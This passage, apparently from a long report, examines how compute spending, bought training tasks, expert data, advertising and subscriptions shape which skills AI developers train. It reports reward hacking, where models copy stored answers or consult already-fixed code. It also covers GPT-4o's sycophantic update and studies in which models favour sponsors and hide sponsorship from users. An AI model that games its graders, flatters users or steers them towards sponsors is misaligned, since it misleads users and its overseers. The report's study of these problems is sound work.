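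Much of it probably went on looking for better methods. Researchers can't tell which ideas work until they have tried them, and trying them takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If a developer had 30% less computing power but the same researchers, its progress would be about 15% slower. If it also lost 30% of its researchers, its progress would be 30% slower.

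Tadepalli applies the model to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more research computing to make use of its faster workers, and that counting this extra computing brings AI's share below half.

Kaplan's finding therefore changes what developers spend money on more than it frees them from needing it. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. McCandlish expects progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the search for better methods, even if training runs don't grow much. But AI systems that do research also need chips. If they did all the research, cutting computing power would reduce both labour and the number of experiments, and in Tadepalli's model a 30% cut would again slow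 progress by 30%.

Revenue affects how much computing power a developer can buy, but managers decide how to use it. For example, money from coding agents could pay for work on forecasting. In September, Anthropic began publishing some of these decisions in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, and research done by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

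Six percent of $6.5 billion is about $390 million, so doubling safety research for half a year would cost less than a tenth of the $4.2 billion lost in the 30% example. This is a rough comparison, because safety research is not the same as training safety-relevant skills and a single week may not be typical.

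## What training tasks and expert data do developers buy?

Computing power is of little use for reinforcement learning unless the developer also has a large supply of practice tasks, most of which must be made from scratch. Developers write some of these tasks themselves and buy the rest. They also pay lawyers, doctors and other experts for their time. These purchases show which skills developers want their models to have.

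### How a practice task works

An RL environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model attempts tasks. Barber and Denain, who studied the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, give the example of an imitation Excel in which the model can take actions such as clicking on cells and entering formulas. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. The instruction might be to turn raw sales records into a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one. One imitation program can support hundreds of such tasks.

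The model attempts each task many times. If it gets the table right in, say, five of 64 attempts, training reinforces what it did in those five. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing, because no attempt scored better than another. Buyers therefore want tasks that are difficult but possible. Several people told Barber and Denain that they look for a success rate of at least 2–3%, and that once the rate reaches about 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

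A model can also learn to exploit a poorly designed grader. If the grader checks only the final numbers, the model might find the stored answers and copy them. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. In coding tasks, models have looked at later versions of the software in which a programmer had already fixed the fault. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. It may have safety benefits too, but buyers have a commercial reason to insist on it, because a model that learns to cheat during training hasn't learned the skill they want to sell.

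### Why purchases are good evidence

A developer that buys thousands of practice tasks has to commit money and staff time before it knows how well the model will turn out, whereas it can announce an interest in science or education at almost no cost.

Developers also act as if competitors could learn a lot from what they buy. Scale AI was once one of their largest data suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. According to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), several other developers largely stopped buying from Scale after Meta took over most of the company, because they didn't want Meta to have the data they most wanted. Some developers also pay for exclusive use of a set of tasks, which costs four to five times as much as sharing them with other buyers.

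People who write training tasks may not know which developer they are for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with the data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing sample chatbot questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Managers called the developer only "the client" and never explained the purpose of the project, which stopped two days after she started.

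The amount developers spend is a less reliable guide to what they train on than the kinds of tasks they buy, because some tasks cost much less to make. Mathematics problems often need no simulated program, and developers can produce coding tasks automatically from public software. Kourabi and Patel describe a process that started with 450,000 proposed software changes and produced 21,336 usable tasks. Buying that many at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $4 million and $43 million. A developer that spends little on mathematics or simple coding tasks may still train on many of them.

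### What the Epoch AI interviews found

Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment companies, newer AI labs and frontier developers. Developers first bought coding and mathematics tasks, and coding remains a major source of demand. Newer coding tasks more closely resemble an engineer's whole job and include the software that teams use to discuss and track their work. Demand for mathematics tasks may be falling, partly because mathematical skill doesn't carry over well to other work.

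Office workflows, such as filing an expense report, making slides from a brief and updating customer records, were a fast-growing category of training task. One founder expected demand for them to "explode" in 2026 because "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable." Commercial demand could therefore explain these purchases, but so could the ease of checking the results.

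The interviews and other reports suggest the following prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for three months | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars |

Suppose a developer buys a $20,000 copy of a website and 300 tasks for it at $1,000 each. The tasks make up $300,000 of the $320,000 bill. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing power, which would add $720,000 for all 300. A developer that buys cheap, badly made tasks can therefore waste more on computing power than it saves on the tasks.

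Kourabi and Patel describe how three large developers buy training tasks and data, though some of this is their own estimate. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make them compete on price. Code is still central to its purchases, but it has begun to buy more for biology and for operating ordinary computer programs. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall because it is developing many products at once. It has bought hundreds of copies of websites to train ChatGPT Agent. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams choose environments, mainly for coding, computer use and machine learning.

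Anthropic's interest in code and OpenAI's interest in agents match the products each was selling. But the purchases can't show whether demand came first, because a company also finds it easier to sell what its models already do well.

### Experts for hire

Mercor began as a recruitment service and now finds professionals to write and grade training tasks. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of that came from companies that build AI models. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which cites a financial document obtained by The Information. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October. All these revenue figures include the money Mercor pays to the experts, which is about two-thirds of its revenue.

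Moreau (2026) reports in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* that Surge AI, a competitor that lists Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among its customers, earned $1.4 billion in 2025. Kourabi and Patel had put its annualised revenue closer to $1 billion. Surge had raised no outside money before it began funding talks in 2025, so it has had less reason than most companies to publish its accounts.

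Much of the new investment is going into simulated workplaces:

- In July, Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, as Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reported. Deeptune had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.
- Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for training and testing agents, raised $40 million the same month. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, notes that the investors included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.
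- Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs. One of its backers was Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

The experts come from many professions. In October, recruiters offered attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A Mercor job listed on AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*, pays $80 to $90 an hour for designing tests based on real mineral-exploration data.

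These rates mostly reflect what people could earn elsewhere, so a legal rate more than three times the programming rate doesn't necessarily mean developers want legal skill that much more. Nobody publishes how many hours developers buy of each. The range of skills they buy is better evidence of what they want. Kourabi and Patel also report growing spending on photography, music and design, so developers are buying well beyond the few skills that now earn most of their revenue. Some may expect to sell these skills later, and others may want a model that is good at everything.

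Mercor's account of demand is also a sales pitch. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He wrote that "labs want models that do economically valuable work" and that every job will need its own agents. Mercor hopes to sell training and testing for all of those jobs. By 2028, it expects to earn more from start-ups and large companies outside the AI industry than from model developers.

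Developers still spend far more on computing power than on tasks and experts. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, which would be small compared with its computing costs. On Sacra's figures, even Mercor's annualised revenue from all its customers was less than a tenth of Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

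Developers spend less on training tasks and expert data than on computing power, but this spending can still strongly affect which skills a model gains. Computing power can improve almost any skill, while a set of accounting tasks mainly improves accounting. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that collections of expert work are one of the main reasons models keep improving in new fields.

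### Chinese developers buy from the same companies

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Two entrepreneurs said they had heard this figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers many kinds of data work, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that nobody has published a separate figure for RL environments.

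In November a ChinaTalk investigation connected nine companies, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, with work for Chinese developers, though the evidence varied by company. Data seen by ChinaTalk indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and that those environments played a large part in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

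Mercor has published a result that suggests what a modest purchase of training tasks could achieve. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose success rate on 480 separate test tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost between $400,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor doesn't say that Alibaba bought them, and it has an interest in showing that its tasks work.

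Suppliers can adapt environments or sell the same ready-made data to several customers. If they resell to Chinese developers what they first built for American ones, Chinese models will tend to acquire the same strengths, even if Chinese customers want something else. This trade looks likely to grow. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, have criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, rejects the accusation that these sales help anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

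### Which jobs do the tests cover?

Contracts are secret, but many of the benchmarks that developers aim at are public. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, maps the American jobs that benchmarks cover. It uses a government database that divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. An AI model matched the questions in 29 benchmarks to these tasks. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it, and an occupation as covered if it had at least one covered task.

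By this standard, the benchmarks covered 208 occupations but only 924 tasks, about 5% of the total. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Some groups of occupations had much better coverage than others:

| Group | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
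| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Coverage also rose with an occupation's wage bill, its average pay multiplied by its number of workers. This held even after Mercor accounted for how much AI could help with each task. For example, the benchmarks covered lawyers' work well but almost none of legal secretaries' work, which AI could help with about as much.

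This suggests that money influences what people choose to test, but Mercor's method may exaggerate the link. The company chose benchmarks of economically valuable work, so some of the connection with wages comes from that choice. It also limited the number of benchmarks from each group because software engineering would otherwise have dominated the map, and it calls the results provisional. Mercor sells tests, so a map showing which occupations lack them also advertises its business.

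*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) had reached a rather different conclusion with a similar method. It examined 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and found that they overwhelmingly concentrate on computing and mathematics, mainly programming. Computing and mathematical occupations account for only 7.6% of American employment. Management received 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law 0.3%, although people do most of this work on computers and management is especially valuable. Wang and colleagues therefore think that convenience explains the pattern better than economic value.

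The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Benchmarks can cover some work from five of the seven legal occupations even if law makes up a tiny share of all the questions. Wang and colleagues also included many academic benchmarks, while Mercor selected tests that resemble paid work. *JobBench* (2026), which introduces another workplace benchmark, describes OpenAI's GDPval and similar tests as "scoped primarily by economic values." In Wang and colleagues' data, GDPval's 220 tasks touched 48% of the broad areas of work, compared with 13% for the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. Economic value may therefore have influenced newer tests of professional work more than it has influenced benchmarks in general.

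Both maps are only indirect evidence of what developers buy. An employee of an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

### Few visible purchases for safety-relevant skills

Very little of this spending seems aimed at safety-relevant skills. Barber and Denain's survey of the market mentions no environments for forecasting, reporting uncertainty or finding errors in another model's reasoning, and neither do the contracts, job advertisements and investments described above. Wang and colleagues also found that benchmarks rarely test interaction with other people, which skills such as negotiation require.

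Some buyers want tasks in AI research. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, has offered to pay for several kinds, including one in which a model tries to train a small language model as fast as possible. Teams at Google DeepMind have also sought machine-learning tasks. Training on such tasks could help with safety research, but also with the automated AI research that MacAskill fears.

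The closest thing to a safety-motivated project is an attempt to repair environments. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in the software's change history. They plan to place staff inside Chinese companies to find and fix such faults. They say several companies are interested, but developers assign few people to the problem because they don't want to slow capabilities work. CMLKevin and Sun are looking for donations and investment, so their project isn't yet evidence that developers will pay for the service. The repairs would make training more reliable but wouldn't necessarily teach a model any safety-relevant skill.

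Developers may be creating safety-relevant tasks privately. Barber and Denain report that developers are moving more task creation in-house, which lets them avoid paying suppliers' profit margins, keep their training priorities secret and use their own expertise in AI research. Safety researchers could write their own tasks for the same reasons. But if a developer wanted to train forecasting or policy advice on the scale of office work, it would probably have to recruit many outside experts, and job advertisements would likely show some sign of this.

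## How do advertising and engagement affect what chatbots are trained to do?

Developers can get some of their training data from users instead of buying it. ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and OpenAI can see whether they keep using the chatbot afterwards. A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions does better when users come back, so it has a strong reason to act on this evidence of what they like.

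Critics worry that advertisements will alter particular answers, for example by leading a chatbot to recommend a sponsored hotel when a better one is available. They also worry that a company competing for attention will train its model to be agreeable or hard to stop using, even in conversations with no advertising. Either could happen without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

### From a business target to a trained model

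A company that wants more people to return to its chatbot each week can run an A/B test, in which it gives a new version of the model to a small group of users and compares how often they return with how often users of the old version do. If the new version's users return more often, the company can release it more widely. Over many releases, the company keeps the versions that bring people back, even though nobody trained the model to do this. The company can also put users' preferences directly into training. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and researchers can base part of that score on what users have liked.

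OpenAI has used data from users both to test its models and to train them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. In reinforcement learning, it combined several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

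The weights matter, for example, when someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one.

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Reward if approval counts for 25% | Reward if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Training switches from favouring the candid reply to favouring the flattering one once approval makes up more than 40% of the reward. Two changes that each add 25 percentage points to the weight of approval could therefore seem harmless when tested separately but change the model's behaviour when combined.

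### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was much more sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

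The update combined several changes, which OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

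OpenAI did not detect the update's sycophancy in testing. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they weren't checking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for it. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and they released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call."

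By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users seem happy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

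ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so advertising can't have been a direct cause. A company can train a model to flatter people just by trying to give them answers they like. OpenAI hasn't shown how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes, so the episode is better evidence that this can happen than of how strong the effect is. Users also put some pressure in the other direction, as their feedback after the release helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days.

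### How ChatGPT's advertisements work

OpenAI set out its rules for advertising in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Fidji Simo, who wrote the post, had earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, as Digiday notes. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first American test on February 9.

ChatGPT's advertising business passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), and $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that in October the business covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers. The figure of about $3 billion from early December relies on Cyber Monday sales. OpenAI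 had aimed for $2.5 billion of actual advertising revenue in 2026, but an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* thought that target almost impossible to meet.

ChatGPT shows labeled advertisements below its answers. Only adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan see them, and OpenAI's rules bar them from conversations about health, mental health and politics. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not the conversations.

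Companies compete for each ad space in ChatGPT in an auction that OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price." In the usual version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. Suppose a hotel chain bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a tour company bids $4 with a relevance of 0.8. The tour company wins by 3.2 to 2.5. It pays about $3.13 a click ($2.50 divided by 0.8), which is just enough to match the hotel chain's score.

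By August, most ad campaigns on ChatGPT were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, not for views. Long conversations are valuable to OpenAI when advertisers pay for views, but when they pay for clicks, OpenAI earns more from someone who asks one question about hotels and follows a link than from someone who chats all evening without clicking. Advertising may therefore give OpenAI more reason to make ChatGPT good at helping people shop than to make it addictive.

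OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports an executive saying that ads and answers are technically as well as visually separate. The company also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes it as wanting people not to use the chatbot when it isn't helpful. Outsiders can't easily check either promise. The promise about time is also fairly narrow, since a company could keep it and still prefer model versions that people use more often.

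### Who should pay for free chatbots?

The best argument for advertising is that the great majority of ChatGPT's users don't pay for it. OpenAI argues that advertising lets it offer them better models and higher usage limits.

Advertising brings in $3 billion a year, or about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. That would pay for roughly 360 short questions a year, about one a day, at the list price of GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, so advertising could already support a modest free service. The cheapest subscription costs $96 a year, which many of these users can't or won't pay.

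The Information reported that OpenAI has projected $110 billion of revenue through 2030 from people who don't subscribe, a figure that probably includes shopping fees. If that covers five years, it averages $22 billion a year. Reaching it would take many more advertisements, or much more effective ones. OpenAI says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

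In February 2026, Anthropic decided against advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would consider causes such as stress and habits, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would encourage the company to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation might be short. It adds that advertising could have unpredictable effects because researchers don't yet understand well how the goals they set translate into a model's behaviour.

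Anthropic also says that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company depends on them. This seems plausible, but Anthropic gave up relatively little by forgoing ads, because it earns most of its money from businesses. It acknowledges that the choice has tradeoffs and leaves itself room to reconsider.

Google has taken a middle course, putting advertisements in AI search results but not in its Gemini app. It began placing them in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in October 2024. Google claims that these summaries earn as much from advertising as ordinary results, according to Search Engine Journal. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for advertisements in the Gemini app. A few months later, another executive said that Google was "not ruling them out," according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves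 door open to ads in Gemini*. The app still had none that spring, while Google was testing them in AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine, according to ARY News' *Google considers adding ads to Gemini app after search AI testing*.

Google could wait to put advertisements in Gemini because its search engine already makes a lot of money. OpenAI had no such income, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that delaying advertisements "risks the entire company," as quoted in PPC Land's *Why Google won't put ads in Gemini*. Meta can profit from a chatbot without putting advertisements in it. In October 2025, it announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to help choose the advertisements they see on its social networks.

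### What models do when asked to favour a sponsor

No public evidence shows that advertisers have changed ChatGPT's answers, but researchers have tested what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged them to favour certain airlines but left the decision to them. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

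Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). In another test, however, when Claude suggested a sponsored alternative to a flight the user had already chosen, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

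*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. This suggests that the models could easily compare the flights and that the sponsorship mostly affected their default behavior. In another test, the researchers told models to promote payday lenders, and both OpenAI models mentioned them to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials.

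Such percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In an early run, Maier and colleagues gave the model that graded the answers too little space to finish its reasoning, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be under 5%.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much this matters to real shoppers by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. A fifth of the books were randomly made "sponsored," so a person choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books; anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

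| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

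Placement alone made little difference, but persuasion led to a rate nearly three times the search engine's. The labels didn't reduce that rate by a statistically significant amount. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead.

ChatGPT's current advertisements are closer to the neutral chatbot in the table's second row than to the persuasive ones. A company might be tempted to go further, since advertisers would presumably pay much more for a method that more than doubles their sales. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling such influence by auction. Brands would bid for how prominently they feature in a generated answer, and the system would adjust the model's internal activity to match. The auction would also account for any harm to the quality of the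 answer.

Advertising can also affect a model whose developer doesn't accept it. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites with and without common sales techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time on sites without these techniques, but only 63% of the time on sites with sponsored placements. In one comparison, moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. Customers who rely on shopping agents have a reason to want models that resist such techniques, so commerce also creates some demand for better judgement.

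### Do people reward flattery?

Experiments since the GPT-4o episode suggest that sycophancy is common and that people often like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on personal questions. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

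The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or a more balanced one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced afterwards that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Every measure that a product team would normally look at improved even though people's judgement got worse. The study recorded what people intended to do, but not whether they actually used the model again.

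Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not solve this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of one three-week study, people were almost as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic model as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

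*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people rated an objective version of a chatbot 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary version 4.4. Two deliberately sycophantic versions both scored lower than the ordinary one. People may therefore dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extra flattery. Conversation length hardly differed, at 3.6 exchanges with the objective version and 3.3 with the most sycophantic. If this holds more widely, training on ratings is more likely to produce flattery than trying to lengthen conversations, and a developer's promise not to maximise time spent won't prevent that flattery.

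Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward agreement in the moment. Paid graders don't fully solve the problem, because people without expertise tend to reward fluent, confident, long answers. Kazeev and Phan would score models on forecasts and on whether their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Both skills are relevant to safety, and training on approval can work against them, because a model that admits it is unsure may get fewer thumbs-up clicks even if it is more accurate.

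### Persuasion as a product

A developer can refuse advertising in its own chatbot and still sell to advertisers. Anthropic says its models have helped many customers in the advertising industry, who can use them, for instance, to write advertisements or answer buyers' questions. Online shops want sales agents too. Salvi and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025. Google says some shoppers can buy from Etsy and Wayfair inside the Gemini app, so Gemini can help make a sale without showing advertisements.

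Salvi and colleagues cite many experiments in which language models matched or surpassed people at persuasion, though most of that research concerned social and political opinions and relied on questionnaires. Sales teams would pay for a model that is just as good at persuading shoppers.

In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot with warnings and labels got more people to choose sponsored books than the one that hid its intent. A company therefore wouldn't necessarily sell more by hiding its chatbot's intent to persuade.

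It isn't clear that marketing customers have changed what developers train models to do. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in persuasiveness among models from five companies, so general training may produce this skill without much special effort. But a developer that wanted to improve it would have an excellent training signal, because advertising systems record within hours or days whether someone clicked or bought. OpenAI already collects such data to measure how advertisements perform, though nothing public suggests that it uses the data to train ChatGPT's answers.

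### Would subscriptions be any better?

Subscriptions also reward a company for keeping people happy. If 5% of customers cancel a $20 plan each month, the average customer stays for 20 months and pays $400. If a friendlier model cuts cancellations to 4%, the average customer stays for 25 months and pays $500, or 25% more.

The pull is not quite the same as with advertising, because each way of charging rewards different behaviour:

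| What the customer or advertiser pays for | What earns the developer more |
|---|---|
| Each view of an advertisement | More conversations, or longer ones |
| Each click on an advertisement | More conversations about things to buy |
| A fixed monthly subscription | More renewals, ideally from people who use little |
| Each token | More tasks, or longer ones |

Willison got $2,180 of tokens for $200, which suggests that a heavy user on a fixed plan can cost more to serve than the plan brings in. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore wants people to keep subscribing, but not necessarily to chat for longer.

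Whether selling subscriptions leads to flattery probably depends on how easily customers can discover bad answers. A programmer soon finds out when code doesn't run and may cancel. Someone who is told they were right in a quarrel with their sister may never learn otherwise, and may renew partly because the chatbot agreed with them. Anthropic refuses advertising, which removes the incentive to steer that person towards a purchase, but the company still earns more if they like Claude enough to keep paying.

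## Is demand the cause, or is something else?

Developers sell coding agents, buy coding tasks and advertise scores on coding tests. That is what one would expect if customers' money decided which skills they train. But developers might have trained the same skills anyway, and then found that coding was what they had to sell. There are four main rivals to the demand explanation:

- Developers may train whatever they can easily check, and code is easy to check.
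- They may want help with their own research, which largely consists of writing and running software.
- Practice at coding may make a model better at other tasks.
- Staff and leaders may want a model with general intelligence, whatever sells, and see coding as a step towards it.

### What each explanation predicts

The effort developers put into coding can't show whether demand is the cause, because all five explanations predict it. Skills that are either profitable or easy to check, but not both, are more informative.

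| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable | Coding | Management advice |
| Little direct revenue | Mathematics, short-range forecasting | Ethical deliberation |

The next table shows roughly how much effort each explanation predicts for each skill.

| Explanation | Coding | Management advice | Mathematics | Forecasting | Ethical deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay for it | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
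| It is easy to check | High | Low | High | High | Low |
| It speeds up AI research | High | Low | Some | Some | Low |
| It transfers to other tasks | High | Unclear | High | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developers want general intelligence | High | High | High | High | High |

Companies pay consultants a great deal for management advice, yet benchmarks rarely test management, which suggests that demand isn't the only cause. Physical work doesn't explain the gap, since Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital. In architecture and engineering, 71% of the work is digital, but these fields account for only 0.7% of the benchmark examples. A preference for work that is easy to check would explain both gaps.

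But developers can pay to make a skill easier to check. They hire lawyers and other experts to write detailed marking criteria, which another model can then use to grade answers. They are most likely to do this where they expect to earn the money back. The growth in training tasks for office work therefore fits a combination of demand and ease of checking better than it fits either cause alone.

Forecasting is harder to interpret. Anyone can see whether a predicted event happened, but one outcome is little evidence of whether the forecast was good. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, one model might forecast 70% and another 60%. A grader could score each forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The better model's average penalty would be 0.21 and the other's 0.22. Chance affects each score so much that it would take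 about 340 independent questions like this to tell the models apart with reasonable confidence. A developer could use old questions to avoid waiting, but it would have to make sure the model hadn't already seen the answers.

The Epoch AI interviews mentioned no purchases of forecasting environments. Low demand would explain that, but so would noisy grading.

### Mathematics as a counterexample

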